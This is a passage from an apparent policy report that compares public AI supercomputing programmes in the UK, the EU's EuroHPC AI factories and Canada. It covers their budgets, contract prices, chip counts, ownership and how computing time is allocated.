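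In every call so far, applicants have asked for more computing time than was available, in some cases ten times as much. This is weak evidence of how large a machine should be, because people ask for more of something when it is free. McIntosh-Smith told Olson that charging a fee would push out some projects of value to society. In a May 2026 survey, 87 per cent of users said they could not have done their work without free access. That is better evidence of need, although respondents had an interest in keeping access free.

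London Economics, a consultancy that the government commissioned to evaluate AIRR, was less concerned about demand. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during set-up and the first months of operation. The evaluators counted 414 projects at 43 universities in that period. They also found that demand was beginning to strain capacity as new groups of users arrived, particularly the Sovereign AI companies.

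A second government-commissioned study, by the consultancy Technopolis, gives demand totals that cannot be used to size a machine. It put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, measured in H100s, and forecast 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the current figure would require about 4 million H100s running continuously, more than twice the computing power of Colossus 2. Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of demand. That would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours a year, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The 15 per cent may be a share of users or survey answers instead of hours.

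### The rest of the AI Research Resource

| Machine or programme | Sum | Hardware | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | £225 million, plus about £75 million to run it for five years | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips | In full service |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Unclear; ITPro gave £75 million | About 1,000 Intel GPUs | In the world ranking at 117th |
| Zenith, Cambridge | £36 million | AMD MI355X chips | Launched |
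| Further expansion of AIRR | Over £1 billion by 2030 | Supercomputers and rented cloud computing | Mostly still to be bought |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | GPUs, model not yet chosen | Under construction; service due in early 2028 |

AIRR began with £100 million in March 2023. The UK government tripled this to £300 million that November, at the time of its AI safety summit, to pay for Isambard-AI and connect it to Dawn.

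Dawn's price is too uncertain to use. At £75 million, each of its GPUs would have cost £75,000, almost twice as much as Isambard-AI's. Salmon puts the first stage of AIRR at £250 million, which would leave £25 million for Dawn, or £25,000 per GPU. Both totals for Dawn could have been calculated by subtracting Isambard-AI's £225 million from a larger total.

The Cambridge expansion, Zenith, has a clearer price. The University of Cambridge announced £36 million to make its AIRR capacity six times as large by spring 2026. Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* reports that £16 million came from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI, so the department's own budget includes less than half of the price. The machine has since officially launched. It uses AMD's MI355X chips, which makes AIRR less dependent on Nvidia but requires users to adapt some of their programs.

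A sixfold increase adds five times Dawn's capacity, at about £7 million for each Dawn's worth of computing. Even on the lower estimate, that is less than a third of what the government paid for Dawn in 2023. Newer chips explain much of the fall in price. Cambridge also already had an operating centre, and "six times" may partly reflect a change in how the university measures speed.

Cambridge runs another new AI supercomputer, Sunrise, but it should not be added to these sums because the energy department paid for it outside AIRR. Sunrise cost £45 million, draws 1.4 megawatts and serves fusion energy research, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority's page *SUNRISE*.

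### The twentyfold target

In July 2025 DSIT promised to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 exaFLOP per second to 420 by 2030, for "over £1 billion". The starting figure is the speed of Isambard-AI alone. Reaching the target with Isambard-AI's chips would take about 109,000 of them and 100 megawatts of power.

The budget assumes that computing will become much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost £10.7 million per exaFLOP per second, while adding another 399 for £1 billion allows only £2.5 million each, less than a quarter as much. Zenith's price suggests that a fall of this size is possible, and DSIT plans to spend much of the money late, including over £300 million in 2029, when it can buy newer chips. The target would also be easier to meet if officials counted 4-bit calculations, because recent chips do more of these per second than 8-bit ones. DSIT described an exaFLOP only as 10¹⁸ calculations per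 second, without specifying the number format.

On the other hand, the £1 billion has to cover more than Isambard-AI's £225 million did. DSIT intends to rent part of the capacity from cloud companies and to let private partners design, build and perhaps operate some of the machines. Rent includes electricity, staff and the supplier's profit. If the £1 billion must cover several years of these costs, the amount left for hardware could be far smaller.

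The Bristol team would like some of the money to build in a field opposite its current machine. Olson reported that the team has secured access to ten times as much power there but is still looking for funding. In June 2026 the government also published a plan for AI hardware, and the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) reported that the government would spend $1 billion on an AI supercomputer with British chips. That is close to the £750 million ceiling for the Edinburgh machine, so the two may be the same project, which should be checked before both are counted in a total for British plans.

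### Edinburgh's supercomputer, cancelled and revived

The Edinburgh machine has already been cancelled once, which shows that announced funding can be withdrawn. In 2024 the new Labour government cut £800 million that its predecessor had promised for it, according to Futurescot. The two sides have argued since then about whether anyone had set the money aside. Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025) reported that the university had built a £31 million wing for the computer before the cut. In June 2025 the government reversed its decision and offered up to £750 million.

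The new machine will replace ARCHER2, the national supercomputer that the University of Edinburgh ran for scientific simulation, and will also handle AI work. It should perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second, about fifty times as many as ARCHER2, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. This target is a poor guide to the machine's speed in AI training, which will depend on chips that nobody has chosen yet.

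Construction began in June 2026. Contractors are extending the wing built for the earlier project, raising its power supply from six megawatts to 30. The computer can use 24 of these, almost five times the power of Isambard-AI. It will occupy a building the size of a supermarket, whereas Isambard-AI is housed in a set of containers. Cooling and electrical equipment will fill about 70 per cent of the building. It is unclear whether the £750 million includes this work or the electricity the machine will use.

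The tender opened at the end of July 2026. EPCC (2026) expects a winner in early 2027 and a working service in the first quarter of 2028, although DSIT had planned for 2027. Until there is a contract, the £750 million is only a ceiling, so dividing it by a guessed number of chips would not give a useful unit price.

UKRI has closed ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement will be ready, a decision that EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, called inexplicable. Researchers who relied on the machine will have to find computing time elsewhere. Neither the old £800 million figure nor the new £750 million one accounts for this effect of the delay.

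## EuroHPC AI factories, co-funded by the EU and host countries

EuroHPC JU already does much of what the managers of a joint facility would have to do. It buys supercomputers with money from several governments, owns them and shares out the computing time. The EU founded it in 2018 and made it a legal entity that can own property and sign contracts. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, its members are the EU, 38 participating states and three private members. Some of these states, such as Norway and Türkiye, are outside the EU.

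Since July 2024, EU law has allowed EuroHPC JU to buy supercomputers designed for AI and to set up centres called AI factories around them. EuroHPC JU has chosen 19 sites. By the end of August 2026, it had signed contracts worth about €970 million for new hardware at six of them. The EU pays half of this, and the host countries and their partners pay the rest.

### What an AI factory contains

An AI factory consists of an AI supercomputer, a large data centre and services for AI developers, according to a summary by the Council of the EU. The services are mainly for start-ups and other small firms, which get them free. HammerHAI, the factory in Stuttgart, offers training courses, advice on tools and risk management, and test access to its partners' computers. Mimer, the Swedish factory, had already helped more than 200 companies when EuroHPC JU ordered the factory's supercomputer in April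 2026.

The 2024 law let EuroHPC JU provide the hardware by buying new machines or upgrading some of its old ones (EuroHPC JU, 2024). It could also name a centre that already hosted one of its supercomputers an AI factory, if that machine was large enough to train general-purpose AI models (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

Fifteen of the 19 factories are to get a new machine, and Barcelona is upgrading its existing one, MareNostrum 5. The other three rely on supercomputers from EuroHPC JU's earlier programmes: JUPITER in Germany, Alice Recoque in France and Daedalus in Greece. These count as "existing" only because EuroHPC JU had planned them before it chose the factories. JUPITER is running, but Alice Recoque will not arrive until 2027, and contractors were still installing Daedalus in January 2026.

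Several factories opened in April 2025 with older computers and are still waiting for their own. The Italian factory, IT4LIA, uses Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. In May 2025, EuroHPC JU ordered an AI upgrade for Leonardo with 166 GPU servers (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025)), and the upgrade opened thirteen months later. A factory can therefore begin helping users long before its main hardware arrives, so its opening doesn't necessarily add any computing capacity.

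Another 13 countries or regions have an "antenna", an office that supports local users and gives them remote access to a factory elsewhere. The British antenna, at EPCC in Edinburgh, works with HammerHAI. EuroHPC JU describes antennas as a way to extend the network without buying a supercomputer for every country. Only the 19 factories have or will get a supercomputer, so counting all 32 factories and antennas as computing centres would overstate the number by about two-thirds.

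### The budget for the factories

EuroHPC JU chose the factories in three rounds, and officials have since published several totals that overlap.

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| €1.5 billion | The first seven factories, chosen in December 2024 |
| About €485 million | Six more, chosen in March 2025 |
| €2.6 billion | All 19 factories and the 13 antennas |
| €8.2 billion | EuroHPC JU's total budget |
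| About €10 billion | Investment in European supercomputing and AI factories, 2021–2027 |

The first three totals combine EU and national money. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported the €1.5 billion, and ActuIA's *EuroHPC selects six new sites including one in France* gave the €485 million. The €2.6 billion comes from a slide presentation, EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026). Subtracting the first two totals from the €2.6 billion leaves about €600 million for the antennas and the last six factories, which EuroHPC JU (2025) selected in October 2025.

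The €8.2 billion figure, from EuroHPC JU's *Leading the Way in European Supercomputing*, is the most likely to mislead, because besides the factories EuroHPC JU pays for general scientific supercomputers, ten quantum computers, 67 research projects and a network of training and advice centres. The €8.2 billion probably includes much of the €2.6 billion, so the two should not be added. The €10 billion figure is broader still and appears to overlap with both.

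Six of the first seven factories needed new hardware, and their contracts come to €972 million, or about 65 per cent of the €1.5 billion total. The seventh, in Greece, relies on Daedalus. The remaining €530 million or so may pay for electricity, staff and user services, since EU law allows support for all three. Some of it may also be money that the hosts planned to spend in 2024 and have not committed. Neither Data Center Dynamics nor EuroHPC JU itemises the total.

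Average costs per factory are not much use either. The second round averages €81 million per factory, but the German and French factories rely on JUPITER and Alice Recoque. If nearly all the money went to the other four, they would get up to €121 million each.

### The signed contracts

EuroHPC JU's contracts are easier to compare than its programme totals, because every contract price covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. The table lists the six contracts for new AI factory hardware, plus JUPITER and Alice Recoque.

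| Machine and place | Signed | Sum | AI chips | Other hardware in the sum | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | March 2026 | €55 million | Nvidia GB200; number missing | Storage; European chips for running finished models | Planned for April to June 2026, with service later that year |
| IT4LIA, Bologna | April 2026 | €290 million | Nvidia GB200; number missing | Storage; European chips for running finished models | Date missing |
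| LUMI-AI, Kajaani | August 2026 | €387.8 million | AMD MI430X; number missing | AMD general-purpose processors | In service in 2027 |
| MeluXina-AI, Bissen and Bettembourg | July 2026 | €80 million | 1,008 Nvidia GB200 GPUs | File storage | Installation from autumn 2026 |
| Mimer, Linköping | April 2026 | €29.76 million | Type and number missing | Storage for sensitive data | Installation from 2026 |
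| MareNostrum 5 upgrade, Barcelona | January 2026 | About €129 million | Type and number missing | Storage, network and cooling | Installation from early 2026 |
| Alice Recoque, near Paris | November 2025 | €354.8 million | AMD MI430X; number missing | A section with European general-purpose processors; storage | 2027 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | October 2023 | €273 million | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | A section with European general-purpose processors; fast storage | Opened September 2025 |

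EuroHPC JU's announcements call most of these sums "budgets", but other sources confirm that some are contract values. Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's journal of public purchasing, gives €273 million before VAT for JUPITER. In *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*, CSC, the Finnish computing centre that will house LUMI-AI, gives the same €387.8 million as EuroHPC JU. Milburn's *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden* (2026) reports a five-year contract worth €30 million, so Mimer's price probably includes five years of maintenance.

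The number of chips is the largest gap. Of the six new contracts, only the one for MeluXina-AI in Luxembourg comes with an exact count. EuroHPC JU (2026) expects its 1,008 GPUs to reach over 20 exaFLOP per second, or about 0.02 each. HammerHAI and IT4LIA use the same Nvidia design, so their advertised speeds allow a rough estimate:

- HammerHAI, at over 15 exaFLOP per second according to EuroHPC JU (2026), would have about 750 GPUs;
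- IT4LIA, at over 160 exaFLOP per second according to EuroHPC JU (2026), would have about 8,000.

These estimates assume that EuroHPC JU measured speed the same way for all three machines and that the European chips add little. The IT4LIA estimate looks doubtful because it would put the price per chip at less than half of MeluXina-AI's. A discount for a large order probably wouldn't explain the whole gap. IT4LIA's €290 million can't give a reliable unit price until EuroHPC JU publishes the actual number of chips.

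The advertised speeds are also a poor way to compare the new machines with JUPITER. JUPITER's 24,000 chips have a combined rated AI speed of 80 exaFLOP per second, according to EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025). By these ratings, each GPU in MeluXina-AI is six times as fast as a chip in JUPITER. However, JUPITER's rating is for 8-bit numbers and, like the British government's figures, includes the speedup from skipping zeros. The newer machines' ratings are probably for 4-bit numbers, which roughly double a recent chip's rated speed. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in number format.

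Planned chip counts are even less reliable than advertised speeds. EuroHPC JU earlier said that MeluXina-AI, the Luxembourg factory's machine, would have more than 2,100 AI chips, over twice as many as the contract provides. EuroHPC JU may have planned for a cheaper or slower chip, so the machine's computing power may not have halved. But a budget based on the announced number would have been wrong by a factor of two. EuroHPC JU expects its largest factories to have about 25,000 advanced AI chips each, and JUPITER is the only machine in the table known to come close.

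### What else the contract price includes

These contracts also pay for hardware that an AI-only centre might not want. JUPITER and Alice Recoque both have a section of general-purpose processors for scientific programs that run badly on GPUs. Dividing the whole price by the number of AI chips therefore overstates the cost per chip of an AI-only machine.

European industrial policy also affects the price. JUPITER's general-purpose section uses Rhea, a processor designed in Europe with EU support, and both HammerHAI and IT4LIA include chips from the Dutch company Axelera AI. In the JUPITER tender, technical design counted for 50 points, service quality for 12, and "EU added value and collaboration" for 16, which leaves at most 22 points for cost if the total was 100. A group of countries that wanted only cheap computing would weigh the bids differently and might pay less.

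Other costs fall outside the contract. JUPITER's hardware includes 20 petabytes of fast flash storage, but the much larger disk and backup systems were a separate purchase, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. NVIDIA says the machine stands in a modular data centre of 50 containers. The official contract description does not mention a building, so the €273 million may not include one. Isambard-AI's £225 million did include its containers, so the British and German prices are less similar than they look.

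### How long the purchases took

The first seven factories were supposed to have their machines by the end of 2026. The largest new machine, LUMI-AI, will miss that date. EuroHPC JU chose the Finnish site in December 2024, opened the tender in May 2025 and signed the contract 15 months later. Users will get access in 2027, more than two years after the site was chosen.

| Machine | Tender opened | Contract signed | Months between |
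|---|---|---|---|
| MeluXina-AI | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 |
| IT4LIA | October 2025 | April 2026 | 6 |
| JUPITER | January 2023 | October 2023 | 9 |
| HammerHAI | April 2025 | March 2026 | 11 |
| Mimer | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 |
| Alice Recoque | September 2024 | November 2025 | 14 |
| LUMI-AI | May 2025 | August 2026 | 15 |

The size of the purchase does not explain these differences well. Mimer, the cheapest machine on the list, took almost twice as long to buy as IT4LIA, which cost ten times as much. The two slowest purchases both involved AMD's MI430X, a chip that was not yet available, and in both cases several countries shared the national half of the cost. But three countries also shared the cost of the Barcelona upgrade, which took six months, so shared funding does not have to cause a long delay.

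The time between contract and opening can be even longer. EuroHPC JU signed the contract for JUPITER in October 2023 and opened the system in September 2025, 23 months later. Isambard-AI took that long to go from the first call between officials and the university to regular use.

### Who pays to run the machines

The purchase contracts cover maintenance but leave out electricity and operating staff. For JUPITER, Helmholtz's *Europe's Exascale Supercomputer in Its Starting Blocks* (2023) put the cost of the machine and about six years of operation at €500 million. Subtracting the €273 million contract leaves €227 million, or about €38 million a year. That is 14 per cent of the contract price, compared with 11 per cent for Alice Recoque and 7 per cent for Isambard-AI. JUPITER's true rate may be lower, because the €500 million could include storage or building work that was not in the contract.

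If LUMI-AI's annual running costs were 11 to 14 per cent of its €387.8 million price, they would be between €43 million and €54 million. Over five years, that would add at least €215 million. Sigma2, the company that runs Norway's national supercomputers, describes the LUMI-AI contract as covering the hardware (*Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer*), so LUMI-AI's partners should expect further bills.

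Under the 2024 law, the EU can pay up to half of the purchase price of an AI supercomputer and up to half of its operating costs, including the cost of AI services for users. For EuroHPC JU's older machines, the EU's share of operating costs is half for the largest and 35 per cent for mid-range machines and upgrades.

The host side pays the other half, often split among several funders. For JUPITER, the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each pay a quarter of the total, or about €68 million (EuroHPC JU, *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed*, 2023). Spain, Portugal and Türkiye together pay half of the Barcelona upgrade (EuroHPC JU, *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities*, 2026). Romania belongs to the same consortium but is not listed among the paying countries. In Sweden, the national research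 council pays the whole national half of the Mimer contract, about €15 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

### Who owns the machines

EuroHPC JU owns the AI supercomputers, even though the host countries pay half. The host operates the machine in its own building and can take ownership five years after the machine passes its acceptance test, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 2024 law.

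By then the machine may have little value left. The Mimer contract lasts five years, and the published budgets for Alice Recoque and JUPITER are based on five and six years of operation, respectively. A host that takes over an AI supercomputer after five years gets old chips and presumably pays all the running costs, since the EU would no longer be an owner. Planners can therefore assume that joint ownership lasts for most or all of the machine's useful life.

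The founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the hosting organisation to be in an EU member state. Norway and Türkiye can help pay for a machine in a member state, such as Finland or Spain, and receive computing time, but they cannot host one. The same rule would apply to Canada, which joined in October 2026.

Under the regulation, participating states have equal votes on general administrative matters, but only the EU and the states that contribute resources to a particular supercomputer can vote on buying and operating it. A country that contributes nothing to LUMI-AI therefore cannot vote on how it is run, though its researchers may still be able to use it.

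### Who gets the hours

The EU and the host consortium share computing time according to how much funding each provides. EuroHPC JU allocates the EU's share, normally half, and the consortium allocates the rest. The consortium's partners can divide their share according to what each has paid.

LUMI-AI's six national partners are Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. EuroHPC JU (2026) does not publish their individual shares, but two of the smaller ones are known. Czechia is contributing €7.37 million to the purchase, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026). That is 1.9 per cent of the contract price. If Czechia receives the same share of the hours, it will get the equivalent of seven days a year on the whole machine. Norway's share is just over 3 per cent, or about eleven days. At the contract price,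 a 3 per cent share would cost nearly €12 million, before running costs.

A small contribution can therefore give a country access to a machine that it could not buy alone. Czechia's €7.37 million could buy a quarter of Mimer, the smallest machine in the table. Through LUMI-AI, Czech researchers can occasionally use a system that costs 13 times as much as Mimer. But they will have to share it, and seven days a year will not support a national AI programme.

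Researchers and firms in any participating country can also apply for the EU's half of the time. A Czech team can therefore compete for hours on JUPITER, although Czechia paid nothing directly towards it. Users must be in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU funding programmes. Decisions take about two weeks for small test projects, about a month for scientific AI projects, four months for ordinary large projects and six months for the very largest.

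The AI factories give priority to start-ups and small firms, which can apply for a small trial, a fast-track award or a large allocation. Time on the new machines is free for eligible users, so the factories cannot count on fees to cover much of their running costs. The founding regulation allows limited commercial use of EuroHPC machines for a fee.

The regulation also lets the EU give part of its share, without a competition, to projects it considers strategic, such as Destination Earth, a climate simulation programme. The EU can claim direct access in a health emergency or another crisis, or for security and defence. Under the EuroHPC rules, this time comes out of the EU's share, so a host consortium can still plan around its half. A country joining a similar arrangement would need to know whether such claims come out of the common share or its own.

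From December 2021 to about January 2026, EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. Many of these nodes have no GPUs, so the average cannot be compared directly with the GPU-hours that users get on Isambard-AI.

### The number of GPUs in the network

In January 2026, EuroHPC JU counted 30,324 GPUs in its running supercomputers and another 27,104 that would soon enter service, for a total of 57,428. About 24,000 of the second group are in JUPITER, and the rest are in Daedalus and the Swedish machine Arrhenius. The total excludes Alice Recoque and the six new AI factory contracts.

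| Group | GPUs | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Running in January 2026 | 30,324 | Nvidia A100, H100 and H200; AMD MI250X |
| Expected soon | 27,104 | Nvidia GH200 |
| MeluXina-AI, under contract | 1,008 | Nvidia GB200 |
| Other new contracts and Alice Recoque | Number missing | Nvidia GB200, AMD MI430X and types not yet announced |

The total combines chips of very different speeds. The A100 is a generation older than the H100, and the GB200 is a generation newer. EuroHPC JU expects the factories to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold, but it does not say which number format or starting date it used, so the claim cannot be converted into a number of chips.

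### Why many sites do not make one training cluster

A network with 57,000 GPUs can run thousands of separate projects, but it cannot train one model as quickly as 57,000 GPUs in a single building. During training, each group of chips works on a different batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must combine their results before starting the next round, so if the connection between them is slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

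A supercomputer's internal connections have far more capacity than its connection to the outside. Each GPU in Alice Recoque will have its own 800 gigabit-per-second link, according to EuroHPC JU. The EuroHPC regulation uses "hyper-connected" to mean a capacity of at least 1,000 gigabits per second. A site that just met this standard would have an outside connection only 25% faster than the link to one of Alice Recoque's GPUs.

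Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and send each other one 16-bit number per parameter after every round, which is 16,000 gigabits of data. Over a connection of 1,000 gigabits per second, each transfer would take 16 seconds. Inside a machine, 1,000 GPUs with links of 800 gigabits per second each could move the same amount in 0.02 seconds if they shared the work perfectly. Over 100,000 rounds, the transfers between the sites would add almost 19 days to training.

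A second problem is that a very large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips that hold its parts must exchange partial results many times within each round. Even a short delay between cities would slow every round, so engineers keep these chips close together. JUPITER has 51,000 network connections for its 24,000 chips to handle these exchanges.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the data or by having each site work alone for longer before sharing its results. These methods make training across several sites possible, usually with some loss of efficiency, but the EuroHPC network would still face practical problems. Its machines use chips from Nvidia and AMD, which need different software and run at different speeds, so the faster sites would have to wait or do more of the work. Each centre also has its own queue of users, so the owners would have to clear all the machines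 at the same time.

EuroHPC JU plans to connect the factories in a "federated" network, so that users can move between sites and share resources across borders. This should help a start-up in Vilnius that needs time on a machine in Bologna, but it will not make machines in the two cities work as a single cluster. MeluXina-AI is split between two sites in Luxembourg, so even its 1,008 GPUs may not always work as one cluster.

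If a joint facility aims to train large models, the size of its largest machine therefore matters more than the network's total. EuroHPC's largest is JUPITER, with about 24,000 chips, though the numbers for Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI are not yet known. The planned AI gigafactories are a separate, company-led scheme in which governments will buy computing time at up to seven much larger sites (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)).

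## Canada's sovereign compute strategy, paid out as grants and subsidies

Canada's federal government is offering about C$890 million to an organisation that will design, build and run a public AI supercomputer, and has left the number of chips to the bidders. Most of the other money in Canada's computing strategy helps companies pay for computing that the government will not own.

### How the C$2 billion grew

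The 2024 federal budget provided C$2 billion over five years for AI computing. The government launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024). The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), divided the money into three parts in its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*: up to C$700 million to attract private investment in data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, and up to C$300 million to subsidise firms' computing bills. ISED's briefing for the minister, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), breaks down the public supercomputing money further.

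| Part of the strategy | Original sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | C$700 million | Part of the cost of commercial AI data centre projects |
| Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) | C$705 million | One large public AI supercomputer |
| Secure computing facility | C$95 million | A smaller site for government and industry, including national security work |
| Near-term expansion | C$200 million | More capacity at existing public centres, and a system for analysing health data |
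| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | Part of smaller firms' bills for rented computing |

In April 2026, BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* put the strategy at C$2.4 billion and said it had received more money in the 2025 budget. The official figures add up to about C$2.13 billion. The 2025 budget proposed C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so only C$125.6 million was new. The C$2.4 billion may come from the 2024 budget, where it was the total for all AI measures, according to ISED. That total included C$400 million for other purposes, such as support for start-ups and an AI safety institute.

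In June 2026 the government promised another C$700 million for the Access Fund, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026). The strategy now totals about C$2.83 billion.

The supercomputer's budget is also hard to trace. It rose from C$705 million to C$890 million, and this C$185 million increase is C$59 million more than the new money in the 2025 budget. The gap may arise because the C$890 million covers seven fiscal years and the budget figure covers only five. ISED may also have moved money from the secure facility.

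### A grant for one public system

SCIP will fund a single recipient to design, build, operate and maintain the machine between April 2026 and March 2033. Under ISED's *Program guide*, the lead applicant must be a non-profit organisation, university or college incorporated in Canada. Companies can take part only as partners. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers*, names two likely bidders. Simon Fraser University and Queen's University plan to build a system together, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which pools universities' computers, has also expressed interest.

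The C$890 million does not cover most of the help users will need. ISED plans a separate "service layer" for user support, training, research advice and data services, and the organisation that provides it will also allocate computing time. ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ* tells bidders to leave these costs out of their budgets, and ISED has not published a figure for them. The NAIRR plan's $15 million a year for similar work suggests that the cost could be large.

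The recipient should aim to offer "significant" service within about 18 months of signing its agreement with ISED. A partial system could meet this target, because ISED has not defined "significant" and the recipient may install the machine in phases, as Bristol did.

Foreign companies can supply the chips, but Canadian organisations must own the core equipment or control it by contract. These organisations also need enough technical expertise and access to suppliers' code to check changes to the machine's software. Bidders must plan to use Canadian technology and services where feasible.

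These rules leave some room for foreign involvement. *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), by the law firm Torys, points out that bidders must limit the cases in which a foreign party could restrict use of the machine, but do not have to rule them out. Similarly, they only have to "prioritize" keeping data in Canada.

ISED is stricter about who makes decisions. Canadian institutions, not foreign governments, must decide who can use the machine and for what. Solomon told McLauchlan that Canada would be open to adding the machine to the EuroHPC network. That could work if Canadian institutions kept control of the computing time, but a facility that several governments owned and ran with equal votes would break the rule.

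Applications closed on 1 June 2026, but ISED has not announced a winner, so there is no official hardware to price. ISED had expected to notify the winner in the autumn, but at the end of October Solomon said the announcement would come "early in the new year". If ISED signs an agreement in March 2027 and the recipient meets the 18-month target, service will begin in September 2028, more than four years after the budget that first funded the machine. That schedule also depends on Parliament, and ISED stated in the program guide that the call for applications did not commit it to funding anyone.

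### What ISED specified and what it left open

ISED attributes the C$890 million to decisions in the 2024 and 2025 budgets, whereas NAIRR started from expected users and Isambard-AI from its site's power supply. In ISED's presentation for bidders, *Overview of the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) and Application Process* (2026), officials said they had not required a precise number of GPUs because costs were fluctuating.

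| Subject | What ISED specifies | What bidders propose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | As many advanced GPUs as possible | Type and number |
| Speed | No minimum | Expected performance, with benchmarks for at least three sample uses |
| Power | Enough for significant service in about 18 months, with room to grow | Megawatts at each stage |
| Site | In Canada | One site or several, new or existing |
| Equipment | Canadian ownership or control | Purchase or lease |
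| Timing | Significant service in about 18 months | Date of full operation |
| Access for companies | A portion of the computing time | The size of the portion, and any fees |

The scoring favours large machines, though how strongly is unclear. Technical execution counts for 60 per cent of the score and government priorities for 40 per cent, and bidders can gain marks under both for supporting more GPUs. But the technical part alone has 21 categories, including cooling, software and building security, and ISED has not published their weights. A bidder with fewer chips could still win by having a site ready sooner.

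A good argument for fixing the budget first is that bidders then compete to offer the most computing for the same money, and the government knows the most it will spend. Higher prices remain a risk, however. If the installed price per chip rises by 30 per cent between the bid and the order, the same money buys 23 per cent fewer chips. ISED acknowledged in the program guide that advanced GPU prices had recently risen significantly.

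### How many chips the money could buy

A rough estimate requires three assumptions:

- **Years of service.** If service begins in September 2028, the funding will cover four and a half years of operation.
- **Running costs.** These could be 7 per cent of the purchase price each year, as estimated for Isambard-AI, 14 per cent, as for JUPITER, or the 20 per cent behind the American 45/55 split.
- **Price per chip.** With its share of the network and storage, a chip could cost US$55,000, roughly the price for Isambard-AI, or US$90,000, roughly the price of the newer chips in MeluXina-AI.

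C$890 million is about US$634 million at the exchange rate used in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026).

| Yearly running cost, as a share of purchase price | Share of the budget spent on running | Left for purchase | Chips at US$90,000 | Chips at US$55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 24% | C$677 million | 5,400 | 8,800 |
| 14% | 39% | C$546 million | 4,300 | 7,100 |
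| 20% | 47% | C$468 million | 3,700 | 6,100 |

The Canadian machine could therefore have between 3,700 and 8,800 chips, compared with 5,448 in Isambard-AI and about 24,000 in JUPITER. Peter Wall, a spokesperson for Solomon, told Hemmadi that it would be "one of the world's most advanced public supercomputers". That looks doubtful if the federal grant is the only funding, since the US Department of Energy plans to put 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips in a single research machine, Solstice. The recipient will probably buy faster chips than Isambard-AI's, though, so the chip count understates what the machine could do.

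Money from other sources could raise the estimate. ISED wants bidders to bring in funding from provinces and companies but does not require a fixed share. An extra C$300 million for hardware would add between 2,400 and 3,900 chips. However, a new building or grid connection could use up much of the purchase budget.

ISED usually limits "operational expenditures" to 15 per cent of the funding, though the limit can rise to 20 per cent. This category mainly covers overheads such as administrative salaries, insurance and travel. Operating and maintaining the computing equipment is a separate item, but the overheads also include utilities, so it is unclear where the machine's electricity belongs. A planner who took 15 per cent as the whole running cost would expect C$80 million to C$290 million more for hardware than the amount in the table.

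The recipient also needs a plan for running the machine after March 2033, when the federal funding ends. It may sell computing time to companies and put the revenue back into the system. By then the first chips would be at least four years old, so ISED has asked bidders to estimate what their equipment will still be worth.

### What C$240 million for Cohere buys

The AI Compute Challenge supports computing that the government does not own. Its first award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa is putting $240M into Cohere’s $725M Canadian AI compute plan*, reported that Cohere would use the money to buy computing at a new Canadian data centre built by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The government will pay up to about a third of the project's C$725 million cost.

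In return, Cohere can move some of its model training from the United States to Canada, and other companies can buy computing at the same site. The government gets no chips, and Hemmadi mentions no computing time for public researchers. The numbers of chips and hours are not public, so a unit price cannot be calculated from the deal.

The government could have bought computing time itself and given it to universities or start-ups. At an assumed US$2 per GPU-hour, C$240 million would buy about 85 million GPU-hours, almost twice what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The subsidy instead helps pay for a purchase three times as large, but Cohere decides how to use the computing capacity.

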